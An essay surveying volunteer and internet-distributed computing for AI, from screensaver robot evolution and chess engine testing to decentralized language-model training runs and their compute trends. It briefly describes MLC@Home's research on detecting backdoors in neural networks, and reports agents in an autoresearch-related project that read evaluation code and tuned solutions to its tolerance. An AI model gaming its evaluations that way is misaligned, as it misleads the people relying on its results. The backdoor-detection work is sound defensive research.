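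With a million small models a year, researchers could have measured how steadily the loss falls as models grow from, say, 10,000 parameters to 8 million. A regular trend would have been a reason to try something bigger. But a university group with twenty PCs could have trained about 80 such models in a year, which is enough to plot the trend without volunteers. The trend would also have been a poor guide to what a larger model could do, because a model with 8 million parameters still produces poor text, even when its loss is lower. The transformer was the best new idea, but its advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the run, so small experiments would have missed much of its benefit.

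This changed when gaming cards became fast enough. The table shows the largest model each machine could hold at 16 bytes per parameter, and how long that model would take to train on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Machine | Memory | Speed (FLOP per second) | Largest model | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC meeting climateprediction.net's 2002 minimum, at 2006 speed | 128 MB | 10⁹ | 8 million parameters | 3 months |
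| Average SETI@home PC, 2006 | 819 MB | 10⁹ | 51 million | 10 years |
| GTX 580 gaming card, as used for AlexNet in 2012, at 30% of peak | 3 GB | 4.7 × 10¹¹ | 190 million | 3.5 months |
| 8 GB gaming card, 2020, at Zimmerman and colleagues' assumed speed | 8 GB | 1.7 × 10¹² | 500 million | 7 months |

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and writes grammatical sentences, though its text soon loses coherence. OpenAI trained it on much more text than the table allows for. Even so, a single gaming graphics card from about 2012 onward could have trained a model of that size well enough to show some promise, if its owner had known about the transformer.

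Volunteers could therefore have made the most difference from about 2012 until the transformer arrived in 2017. A thousand of their gaming cards, each training its own model, could have tried several thousand designs a year at a size where the better ones would begin to stand out. That might have produced the transformer, or something like it, a year or two earlier. But a thousand GTX 580s cost about $500,000 at launch, which a company or a large funder could easily have paid if it had expected the experiments to succeed.

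## Volunteer AI projects that were tried

Volunteers were lending computers to AI research by 1998, when a small project evolved programs that steered simulated ants along a trail. Over the next two decades, other projects used volunteers' machines to evolve robots, simulate brain cells and train tiny neural networks. Thousands of people took part, but none of this work led to capable AI. Volunteers' computers helped chess and Go programmers far more.

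### Robots on screensavers

Golem@home grew out of an experiment at Brandeis University. Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, evolved simulated robots from bars, motors that change a bar's length, and artificial neurons that control the motors. They started with 200 designs that had no parts. At each step, their program copied one design, usually one that had travelled farther than most. It then made a small random change to the copy, such as adding a neuron or splitting a bar, and replaced another design with it.

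None of the simulated robots moved for the first few dozen generations. After 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 simulated trials, a typical robot had around 20 parts and could crawl. Lipson and Pollack built three of the robots with a kind of 3D printer. One travelled as far as it had in simulation, about 38 centimetres. The other two travelled 38% and 27% of their simulated distances because their limbs slipped. None had sensors, so they could not react to their surroundings.

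Golem@home put this program into a screensaver. In *RE*, a message to a mailing list, Terry Donaghe (2000) described installing it at work in August 2000 and soon having three-legged robots racing about the screen. Every week or so, a few robots moved to another volunteer's PC, which spread good designs while sending very little data. Internet-based Distributed Computing Projects' *Past Distributed Computing Projects* lists 30,000 participants and says the project ended in October 2001, after one year, but gives no reason. If each participant had completed just one run as long as the published ones, together they would have simulated 3 billion trials.

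More volunteers would probably not have helped much. In *Generative Representations for the Automated Design of Modular Physical Robots*, Hornby, Lipson and Pollack (2003) doubted that search by small variations could reach the complexity that practical robots need, and turned to designs with repeated, reusable modules. *Unshackling evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2014), which Lipson also worked on, looked back at virtual creatures from 1994 and observed that nearly 20 years of faster computers and better algorithms had not produced creatures that were obviously more complex or intelligent. Computers became thousands of times faster in that period, a bigger gain than volunteers could have given most projects.

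The Brandeis experiment is also a small example of hardware changing a result. Lipson and Pollack noticed that simple robots had an advantage on a 16-processor computer, because their simulations finished sooner and they could reproduce more often. The bias would disappear if every robot had to wait for the rest of its generation. Golem@home probably avoided most of the problem because it kept a separate population on each PC, but anyone who pools fast and slow home computers has to watch for it.

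### Seven hundred billion neurons

Intelligence Realm, a Canadian start-up, ran a project called Artificial Intelligence System from 2007 to 2010 with about 6,700 volunteers. The company wanted to simulate a human brain in real time, neuron by neuron. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich had claimed that nobody could do this before 2016, and the company hoped to prove him wrong.

By April 2009 the volunteers had simulated more than 700 billion neurons, about seven times as many as the company thought a human brain contained. According to Internet-based Distributed Computing Projects, each job created 100,000 neurons on one computer, so the figure was a running total from about 7 million jobs. It is less impressive than it looks because neurons in a brain constantly affect one another, while independent jobs on different PCs can't exchange signals as they run. The developers said they had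 programmed very few types of cell and could use the software only to test how much it could simulate.

Information Age's *The distributed brain* reported that the system could do only simple arithmetic. Intelligence Realm still thought it might become conscious, because it would reproduce the processes that make a brain conscious. Even a complete set of realistic neurons would not have reproduced a brain's abilities, which depend on how its neurons are connected, and nobody had a map of those connections. The project closed after three years, again without a recorded reason.

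Other volunteers contributed knowledge rather than computing power. Open Mind Indoor Common Sense collected everyday facts for household robots, and by December 2011, 3,735 people had submitted 1.18 million items. For a time, it gave them a $25 gift certificate for every 1,000 accepted entries. Its method was closer to symbolic AI than to neural networks. The project shows that volunteers could support such a method for eight years, although it did not lead to a capable robot either.

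### A million tiny networks

MLC@Home ran from July 2020 to October 2022 on BOINC, the volunteer-computing software that SETI@home used. John Clemens, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, started it alone. It was the first BOINC project for machine-learning research, though an earlier project called MoneyBee had used a screensaver to train neural networks to predict the stock market.

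Clemens wanted to know whether people could tell what a neural network had learned by looking only at its parameters. Clemens (2021) explains in *MLDS* that this might reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss because it appears only after a secret trigger. Volunteers trained thousands of networks to imitate five simple machines, each with eight inputs and eight outputs. They trained thousands more to imitate the same machines with a backdoor added, so that a particular series of three commands reversed the next three outputs.

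For three of the five machines, at least one simple program could then tell clean networks from modified ones with at least 99% accuracy, without running the networks. The best result was 71% for the fourth machine and 55% for the fifth, where guessing would give 50%. In a harder test with 100 machines, the best program identified the right machine 46% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. The research was useful, but all the networks in each test had the same structure, which made them much easier to compare than networks in real use.

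Clemens did not try to build powerful AI. In his 2021 talk *MLC@Home*, he said that chasing record scores was outside the project's scope. The networks in the first three collections had either 4,364 or 136,846 parameters, far fewer than the roughly 8 million a home PC of 2002 could have held.

Even these small networks did not suit BOINC well. BOINC is designed on the assumption that similar jobs take similar amounts of time, but some networks learned much faster than others. Two good networks could also have completely different parameters, so Clemens had the server test each one on new data instead of comparing duplicate results.

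MLC@Home's final records list 4,219 volunteers and 17,581 computers with credit for completed work. By then the project had collected 1.85 million networks. It ended because Clemens had the data he needed and wanted to analyse it, not because volunteers left. In July 2021, MLC@Home had promised to support at least one other machine-learning project within a year, but Clemens struggled to attract researchers with new experiments. According to BOINC Projects' *MLC@Home*, he also found that some of the image-recognition networks he had planned were quick enough to train locally. In August 2025 he closed the BOINC site for good, writing that nobody had shown interest in continuing it.

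Few researchers without chips tried to use the thousands of free computers on BOINC, probably because most needed something it could not provide, such as closely linked GPUs for a large model. Projects that needed only small neural networks could often run on one university machine, as Clemens discovered.

A newer project did choose a method suited to scattered computers. BOINC Projects' *Axiom Distributed AI* describes an attempt to train networks by Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two neurons when they are active together. Each connection can be adjusted using only local information, so machines need to send each other less data than in ordinary training. Axiom opened in January 2026 and closed in March with 94 registered users and no scientific publications. Its computing power was about 5.4 trillion operations a second, roughly that of one good gaming card in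 2014, which was far too little to tell whether Hebbian learning could work at scale.

### Games that volunteers could play separately

Chess suits volunteer computing because one game does not depend on another. To test a change to a chess program, a developer can have the old and new versions play each other in thousands of games on thousands of computers. Each computer needs only the two versions and sends back wins, draws and losses.

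Stockfish, a free chess program, has worked this way since 2013, when the programmer Gary Linscott set up a testing system called Fishtest. It needs many games because most useful changes are tiny. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player who is d points stronger should score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game on average, counting a draw as half. A 100-point lead gives 64%. A change worth 2 points gives only 50.3%. If 60% of games are drawn, it takes about 48,000 games before such an edge is twice as large as the usual random error.

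At half a minute per game, 48,000 games would keep one processor core busy for 17 days. A thousand volunteers' cores can play them in less than half an hour. Fishtest also reduces the number of games needed by ending tests early. As results arrive, it compares how well they fit two explanations, a real improvement or no improvement, and it ends the test once the results are about 19 times as likely under one as under the other.

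Stockfish gained about 120 Elo points in Fishtest's first year, enough for the new version to score two-thirds of the points against the old one. By mid-2018 volunteers' computers had played more than 800 million test games, using over a thousand years of processor time, and they have since played several billion. People proposed changes, and test games on the pooled computers filtered out the ones that didn't work. For seven years this mostly refined the existing design, a fast search guided by hand-written rules for judging positions. Volunteers had plenty of processors and an easy way to measure success, but they did not use Fishtest to develop a neural-network chess program before DeepMind showed that one could win.

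DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. In self-play, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses those estimates to choose better moves. The network then trains on the finished games, learning to predict the search's moves and the final result. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's chips. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, equivalent to a lead of about 50 Elo points.

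Self-play also divides well among home computers. AlphaZero examined 800 positions for each move in its training games, so a game with 100 moves in total between the two players required about 80,000 runs of the network. A volunteer's machine can do all of this and then send back only a small record of the game. Games from a slightly outdated network are still useful, so training doesn't have to wait for the slowest machine. Updating the network's parameters does require closely linked chips, but it is a small share of the work and can stay on a central machine.

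The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started a volunteer project to reproduce DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero within days of its publication in October 2017. He estimated that the training would take about 1,700 years on one ordinary computer. His version, Leela Zero, usually had around 500 machines connected. Six months after its launch it finished third in an international tournament for Go programs, and it later became stronger than any human player. By the time training ended in 2021, volunteers had contributed roughly 20 million games, compared with 4.9 million for AlphaGo Zero's first version and 29 million for its stronger one.

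By that time another free Go program, KataGo, had overtaken Leela Zero. Its developer, David Wu, made self-play about 50 times more efficient and in 2019 trained KataGo on fewer than 30 GPUs in 19 days. It then outplayed a program that Facebook had trained on thousands of GPUs. Without Wu's ideas, volunteers would have needed about 50 times as many machines to get the same gain. The KataGo project later opened its own volunteer training run, so its users benefited from both Wu's methods and donated computing power.

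Linscott launched a chess version, Leela Chess Zero, in early 2018. In its first major computer tournament that April, it won one of 28 games, drew two and lost 25. In May 2019 it beat Stockfish in the final of the same competition by 53.5 points to 46.5. Volunteers' computers were soon playing about a million games a day. At that rate, AlphaZero's 44 million games would take a month and a half, more than a hundred times as long as DeepMind's chips had needed.

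Leela never played AlphaZero, because DeepMind did not release AlphaZero. But the version of Stockfish that Leela beat in 2019 was two and a half years newer than the version AlphaZero played, and considerably stronger, so by then Leela was probably stronger than the 2017 AlphaZero. The comparison is rough because the two matches used different openings and hardware.

The two Leela projects show that volunteers could reproduce a leading company's result in about a year and a half, at least on a task that is easy to divide among many computers. The volunteers needed DeepMind to publish the method first. Their programs also stayed close to mainstream AI. By 2024 Leela's contributors had replaced its convolutional networks with transformers, which played better on the graphics cards that volunteers owned.

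### A network for ordinary processors

In 2018 another hobbyist, the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu, described a small neural network for shogi, a relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. He called it NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network". Many shogi programmers competed with ordinary processors, and their programs had to judge millions of positions a second, so a network like AlphaZero's would have been far too slow.

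Shogi programs already judged positions quickly by adding up learned values for small patterns, each consisting of a king and two other pieces. After a move, they only had to adjust the total for the patterns that contained the moved piece. Nasu built a neural network that used the same shortcut.

In the chess version, each input stands for one fact, such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". There are about 41,000 possible facts, but at most 30 are true at once for each side. Every fact has its own list of 256 learned numbers, and the network's first layer adds up the lists for the facts that are true. When the knight moves from f3 to e5, the program does not start again. It calculates

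new total = old total − list for the knight on f3 + list for the knight on e5.

Doing this for both players takes about 1,000 additions and subtractions, while adding up all the pieces again would take about 15,000. If a king moves, most of the facts for that side change and the program has to recalculate them. Three small layers then turn the two totals into a score. These layers use low-precision whole numbers, and ordinary processors can multiply many of those at once.

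| | AlphaZero | Stockfish with NNUE, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned parameters | About 23 million | About 10.5 million |
| Multiplications per position | About 1.5 billion | About 17,000 |
| Positions examined per second | About 60,000 | About 1 million per processor core |
| Chips that run the network | Four Google AI chips | Ordinary processors |

A graphics card would be a poor choice for NNUE. The card works best on large batches of positions, but in Stockfish's search, the score of one position usually determines which is examined next. Sending each position to the card and getting the score back would take longer than the calculation itself.

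Hisayori Noda, another shogi programmer, adapted NNUE to Stockfish as an experiment in 2019. Stockfish's developers adopted it in August 2020, after tests on Fishtest measured a gain of about 90 Elo points, meaning the new version scored about 63% against the old. The network slowed the search but evaluated positions so much more accurately that the engine played better overall. In 2023 the developers removed the last of the handwritten rules for evaluating positions.

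Chess is the best available case of hobbyists' hardware leading to a different kind of AI, because two groups of volunteers worked on the same game at the same time with different hardware. The group with graphics cards developed a large network that examines few positions, while the group with ordinary processors ended up with a tiny network that examines a great many. Stockfish, the processor-based program, has won most of the major matches between them since 2020, so its design was more than a fallback for people without better chips.

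But pooled computing did not produce NNUE. Nasu designed it for machines that shogi programmers already owned, and volunteers mainly tested it and later versions. Stockfish's developers later began training their networks on positions from Leela's self-play games, so the small network learned partly from the large one. NNUE is still a neural network trained by gradient descent, not a return to symbolic AI. It saves computation mainly because each position differs from the last by only a piece or two. Few tasks outside board games have that property, so NNUE is weak evidence of what a language system for home computers would have looked like.

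### Sharing automated experiments

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI then working independently, proposed a new use for volunteers' machines. He had released a 630-line program called autoresearch, which gives an AI agent the training code for a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model briefly, and keeps the change if the loss on unseen text falls. In two days the agent raised training efficiency by about 11%. Accounts differ on how many experiments this took. BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* gives 276 experiments and 29 improvements, while Znews' *Thử nghiệm gây chấn động giới AI* gives 700 experiments and 20 improvements.

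Karpathy wanted many agents to work in parallel on different people's machines, as in SETI@home and Folding@home. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying the goal was to emulate "a research community" rather than one doctoral student. In a podcast summarized by CEO Assist, he argued that finding a good change takes a huge number of attempts, but anyone can check it by training the model once more. An organizer could therefore accept suggestions from strangers and use a little trusted compute to check the promising ones. In his own run, finding an improvement took about 10 or 35 experiments, depending on which of two counts is used, and checking it should take one.

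Other developers soon built autoresearch@home, to which participants supply an agent and a GPU. According to Austin Baggio, one of its creators, a shared record lets each agent see earlier experiments, including failures, and build on the best result so far. In four days the group grew from 13 agents to more than 80 and ran over 2,300 experiments.

That was still a small amount of computing. BestHub reports that one agent ran 188 experiments in a day, so a single GPU at that pace could have run all 2,300 in about 12 days. A company with 80 spare GPUs would have needed less than four hours. Ideas were not scarce, since one agent produced 5,895 hypotheses that nobody tested.

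The agents achieved modest reductions in loss, which they measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text with the model's predictions. Halving the batch of text used for each training step allowed more steps and lowered the loss by 0.007. Better starting values and a few related changes lowered it by about 0.004. The best design was a 12-layer transformer. A 16-layer version had 84% more parameters, completed 23% fewer steps in the same time and did worse.

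One agent trained 100 models that differed only in their random starting numbers, and found that the loss varied by about 0.002. If that is the standard deviation, about 50 of 2,300 useless changes would beat the average by at least 0.004 through luck. BestHub acknowledges that many of the reported gains may be noise. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha writes that Karpathy's own version also produced gains in one session that did not appear in the next, and that Karpathy accepted that repeated tests on the same text might select changes that suit only that text.

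Noise makes checking take more computing than Karpathy's comparison suggests. To be reasonably sure of a gain of 0.002, a checker would need about 16 runs, eight of the old code and eight of the new, although finding the improvement may have taken only 10. Fishtest deals with a similar problem by giving the checking to volunteers as well, which works because chess games are short and need little computing.

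Short experiments can also lead researchers to reject ideas that work well only at larger scale, as was partly true of the transformer. The 16-layer model might have won with a longer run. Karpathy suggests trying the best ideas from small models again on bigger ones, but that would leave out ideas that failed on the small ones. An agent that starts from working transformer code and has a few minutes to beat the current best result also has little reason to try anything radically different.

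Some goals have no reliable automatic check. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, used an autoresearch loop to train a model on human preferences and asked 300 people to judge the answers. The automated version did worse than chance, and the only clear wins came with five minutes of human guidance. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, Karpathy told an interviewer that he did not expect gains on measurable tasks to carry over smoothly to "softer" ones.

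Tom Stacey, who writes about computing and energy, points out that strangers who contribute code might attack the machines that check it or exploit flaws in the test. BestHub describes agents in a related project that read the evaluation code and adjusted their solutions to its error tolerance. Stacey also notes that contributors earn mostly reputation and leaderboard places, which may not sustain longer or harder work.

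Karpathy joined Anthropic, one of the large AI companies, about two months after proposing the volunteer version. *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) reports that he took the job on May 19 to use Claude to speed up research on training language models.

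## Trials of training language models over the internet

In July 2020, soon after OpenAI published GPT-3, a few hobbyists on a chat server set out to build their own version and give it away. They named the group EleutherAI. Folding@home had just shown how much computing power the public would lend, and the group considered pooling GPUs in the same way. EleutherAI's *FAQ*, written that October, lists three reasons for not doing so:

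- Training over ordinary connections seemed unlikely to work, because the updates contain so many numbers and are so sensitive to errors. A mixture of experts would be easier to spread over many machines, but the group thought such models performed much worse.
- The group already had access to a lot of computing power. It thought it unrealistic to recruit enough contributors to exceed that, even before allowing for what coordination would waste.
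- Existing methods either offered no protection against saboteurs or would have slowed the work enormously.

The computing power came from Google, which lent its TPU chips to researchers through a free programme and could take them back at any time. In January 2021 CoreWeave offered GPUs as well. EleutherAI (2021), the group's account of its first year, explains that neither side paid the other. In return for the GPUs, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave loudly, try to make the model cheaper to run, and publish it for anyone to use. CoreWeave also liked the idea of "breaking Microsoft's monopoly".

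EleutherAI released models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021 and one with 6 billion in June. It reported that the largest did about as well as OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. All three trained on Google's chips. The group's software for CoreWeave's GPUs was not ready in time for the first two, and a worldwide GPU shortage was delaying the hardware when the group trained the third. EleutherAI never trained a full-size copy of GPT-3. Its volunteers mostly gave their time. They assembled the Pile, a 1.25-terabyte collection of training text. One volunteer recalled joining out of boredom through a Reddit post, then collecting and processing data for a month.

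### Cutting the traffic

Epoch AI illustrates the difficulty with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 235,000 steps. Simple data parallelism needs an exchange of updates at every step. With 32 bits per parameter and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, sending one update and receiving the combined one takes

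2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days.

All 235,000 exchanges would take about 5,000 years, without counting any time for arithmetic.

The most effective remedy is to exchange updates less often. Google DeepMind researchers introduced a method called DiLoCo in 2023, which works in rounds:

1. Every machine starts with the same parameters and trains alone for up to 500 steps on its own share of the data.
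2. Each machine works out how far every parameter has moved since the start of the round.
3. The machines average these movements and use the average to update the shared starting point, from which they begin the next round.

If a parameter starts a round at 5.0 and ends it at 4.6 on one machine and 4.8 on another, it has moved by −0.4 and −0.2. The simplest version averages these movements, so the next round starts at 4.7. With 500 steps per round, the machines communicate 500 times less, which cuts the 5,000 years to ten.

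DiLoCo's averaged updates differ slightly from those of ordinary training because, after the first local step, each machine calculates its gradients from its own slightly different parameters. This makes training less efficient, and the penalty grows with the number of machines. Going from one machine to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Epoch AI extends this trend to 10,000 machines and gets a factor of about six, though nobody has tested DiLoCo at anything like that scale.

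Developers also make each update smaller by rounding every number to 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, or by sending only the largest changes. To avoid losing the small changes, each machine records what it left out and adds it to the next update. If the cutoff is 1.0 and a parameter keeps changing by 0.3 a round, the machine sends nothing for three rounds and then sends 1.2 in the fourth.

In the DeepSeek example, 4-bit numbers would cut the ten years to about 15 months. Sending only a quarter of the numbers would cut that to less than four months, ignoring the extra bits needed to identify which ones were sent. Machines can also keep training while they send part of an update, which avoids much of the remaining delay.

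None of this helps a computer that can't hold the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 11 terabytes of memory, and in DiLoCo every participant needs that much. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by splitting the model's layers among machines, but the machines then have to send intermediate results over the slow links.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora* how Pluralis Research, a start-up, shrank the results that machines pass to one another. Its model represents each token between layers as 5,120 numbers, and a passage has 4,096 tokens. At 32 bits per number, each passage would require sending 671 million bits from one machine to the next, which would take more than three seconds at 200 megabits a second.

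Pluralis designed the model so that every layer can change those 5,120 numbers in only about 51 independent directions, which are the same for all layers. A point known to lie on a particular flat sheet can be located with two coordinates instead of three. In the same way, a machine can send 51 coordinates per token and the next machine can rebuild all 5,120 numbers exactly, which cuts the traffic a hundredfold. The model is more restricted as a result, with 8.6 billion trainable parameters instead of the 12 billion that the same layers would otherwise have.

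Pipeline parallelism over slow links gets easier as models grow. Doubling the width of every layer doubles the data passing between machines but quadruples the arithmetic each machine does, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

### Forty volunteers

*Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) describes an early trial with real volunteers, in which 40 participants used a system called DeDLOC to train a small Bengali language model. The model was of a type called ALBERT, whose layers share parameters, so it had only about 18 million of them. Every participant could hold a full copy, so the trial used none of the pipeline methods.

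DeDLOC uses data parallelism with very large batches. Each device processes text at its own pace, and the devices exchange updates only once the whole group has reached the target batch size. This is mathematically equivalent to training with batches of the same size on one cluster. The software also assigns each device work that suits it, so a computer with a fast connection and no graphics card can just add up the other devices' updates.

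In tests with several hundred active volunteers, at least one participant had network trouble in most training steps, so averaging across all of them at once would usually have failed. DeDLOC therefore averages in small groups. For example, 16 machines in a four-by-four grid can average along the rows and then along the columns, which gives each machine the exact average of all 16. A failure directly affects only one group.

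Diskin and colleagues report that their model performed competitively with models trained on hundreds of data-centre GPUs. This was good evidence that the public could train a model together, but the model was about one ten-thousandth the size of GPT-3.

### Runs on data-centre chips

Much larger runs followed, though not on home computers. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. The run used DiLoCo with 100 local steps between exchanges and 8-bit updates. Machines trained for about 38 minutes, then exchanged updates for seven or eight minutes.

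Only approved participants could join, and the network never had more than 14 machines, each with eight H100s. The Tom's Guide article *Is this the future of AI?* reported during the run that the public could contribute only by renting H100s through Prime Intellect's platform, for around $20 an hour. That was probably the price of a machine with eight chips. These contributors were therefore paying for data-centre time rather than lending their own computers.

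Covenant AI finished a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants helped train it on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 could contribute to each round, and on average 16.9 did. Anyone could join without approval, but the organizers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, the generation after the H100. At eight each, an average round used about 135 chips. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, called this "commodity hardware", although B200s are data-centre chips.

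Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, about 20 minutes, between exchanges. It then divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. One block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange of updates took 70 seconds, with speeds limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures are inconsistent. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading the updates of 19 other participants at 500 megabits a second would take ten minutes. At 500 *megabytes* a second it would take about 75 seconds, so the reported units may be wrong. If so, the run needed connections eight times faster than stated, and few homes have connections that fast.

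Lidin and colleagues also compared the finished model with others, using the same software to test them all. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. In HellaSwag, the model picks which of four endings best continues a description. The compute figures are 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Model | Where it trained | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% | 70.3% |
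| LLaMA-2-7B | Data centre | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7% | 76.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| K2 (65 billion parameters) | Data centre | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B did about as well as LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half the compute. But Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and Covenant AI had better training text to choose from by 2026, so the comparison doesn't rule out that training over the internet lowers quality. Lidin and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to data and training recipes. Another internet-trained model, Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter Consilience, scored 24.2% on MMLU after 1.2 trillion tokens, which is no better than guessing.

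Covenant AI also had to deal with saboteurs and freeloaders, the danger EleutherAI had raised in 2020. A program called a validator applies a participant's update to the model and checks whether the model's loss on a small sample of text falls. Participants receive different text to train on, so if an update helps more on random text than on the text assigned to its sender, the sender has probably copied somebody else's work and gets a negative score. Before averaging the updates, the software scales them to similar sizes so that nobody can dominate the average by sending very large numbers. The validator tests only some participants in each round, to save computation, and ranks participants on their record over time.

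### Gaming cards in the pipeline

Pluralis came closer to using ordinary people's hardware. Between May 14 and June 23, 2026, it trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. Outsiders contributed 330 machines in total, and about 60 were connected at once. Pluralis divided the model into seven stages and assigned each contributed machine to one of the five middle stages. Several machines held copies of the same stage. Every 20 steps, they averaged 5% of their parameters in the background, so they averaged each parameter once every 400 steps.

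Machines came and went constantly, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Around step 40,000 many contributors left at once and the loss rose, but it recovered within a few thousand steps. A conventional training program would have stopped as soon as one machine left.

Avraham and colleagues describe the machines as predominantly consumer GPUs on internet connections, which fits the graphics cards better than the computers they were in. Over the whole run, 55% of the contributed machines had one of Nvidia's two best gaming cards, 22% had a data-centre card, the L40S, and the rest had workstation cards. By late June, the L40S and the newest workstation card made up 58% of the machines connected. Pluralis required at least 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and the median machine had 504 gigabytes. Few people have a gaming PC with even a tenth as much, so many contributors were probably running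 rented or professional servers.

Pluralis also ran much of the system itself, probably supplying about half of the computing power. The first and last stages ran only on its own machines, which had about 30% of the total computing power, and it kept four machines in each middle stage. Because Pluralis had machines in every stage and regularly saved copies of the model, its description of a system in which no single party ever holds the whole model was true only of the contributors.

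The network processed 170,000 tokens a second. Per unit of advertised chip speed, it achieved 63% of an H100 cluster's throughput on a similar model. The network therefore did the work of about 25 H100s in one data centre.

Avraham and colleagues judged the model's quality by comparing its loss with that of a run on an ordinary cluster, where the loss was slightly lower. The cluster run used the same restricted model and the same infrequent averaging, and stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. This is a fair test of the harm done by unreliable machines and connections, but it doesn't measure any harm from the restrictions and averaging. In both this trial and Covenant's, the developers tested their own model.

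Pluralis received requests to join from 612 internet addresses, and 404 of them never got in. It could not accept everyone because copies of a stage diverge as their number grows, so it left the slowest stage short of machines.

Even without that limit, recruitment would have been a problem. If one machine from each of the 612 addresses had joined at the same time, each as fast as those in the middle stages, their combined advertised speed would have been less than that of 300 H100s. EleutherAI's doubt about finding enough contributors has held up better than its doubt about mixtures of experts, a design DeepSeek now uses for its main models.

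CrowdGPT, a community project, resembles SETI@home more closely. In December 2026 it was inviting individuals to train a small shared model. CrowdGPT's description of the model, *Crowd-v1*, gives its size as both 657 million and 502 million parameters. The listed design works out to 658 million. The lower number fits the same design with a smaller vocabulary, so it is probably left over from an earlier version. A model of this size can be trained on one good gaming graphics card.

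CrowdGPT's published parameters are still random numbers, so there is no result to judge yet. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in a day and a half. If CrowdGPT succeeds, it will show that home users can cooperate to train a model, but a model this small does not need their combined computing power.

### Distance from the leading models

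In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation used for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the computation used in the largest internet training runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while that used in the leading developers' runs was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would match the leading developers' runs around the middle of 2031.

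Epoch AI expects methods like those above to allow much larger runs, but it is less confident that developers can gather the chips. It looked at how large other shared networks had become, including Folding@home at its peak and Bitcoin, whose machines and buildings are worth about $30 billion. From their sizes, it estimated that today's training networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold. At the current pace, that would allow three to six more years of growth. Epoch AI concluded that internet training was unlikely to catch up this decade, and that if it did, the methods that reduce traffic would still put it at a disadvantage.

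The runs of 2026 make catching up look less likely.

| Run | Machines at one time | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | About 135 B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B, June 2026 | About 60 outside machines and 44 of Pluralis's own | 3.1 × 10²² |

To grow twentyfold from the top of Epoch AI's range, training over the internet would have needed a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used one twenty-fifth of that, and it was already in training when Epoch AI wrote its forecast. Pluralis-8B was smaller than INTELLECT-1. If nobody has trained a larger model over the internet since March, and the leading runs have kept growing fivefold a year, the leading runs now use about 5,000 times as much compute as the largest internet run, up from about 1,000 times. The 5,000 figure is uncertain because the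 leading companies rarely publish their training compute.

The gap with less wealthy laboratories is also large. DeepSeek used about 20 times as much compute for V4 as Covenant AI used for Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B used about one and a half times the compute of GPT-3, which EleutherAI had hoped to copy, but it came out almost six years after GPT-3.

The Fair Observer opinion piece *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) argues that developers have answered every major objection to decentralized training. It credits Pluralis with "thousands" of graphics chips, although Pluralis counted 330 outside machines over the whole run. It also says both 2026 runs took place entirely outside corporate data centres, which is hard to reconcile with participants who each needed eight B200 chips.

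Trial-and-error training suits the internet better than the initial training on text. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect started from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines wrote attempts at problems, software scored the attempts automatically, and a smaller group of machines used the scores to update the model. Attempts from a slightly outdated version of the model were still useful, as in the self-play of the Leela projects, so neither group had to wait for the other. Writing the attempts took about four times as much computing power as updating the model.

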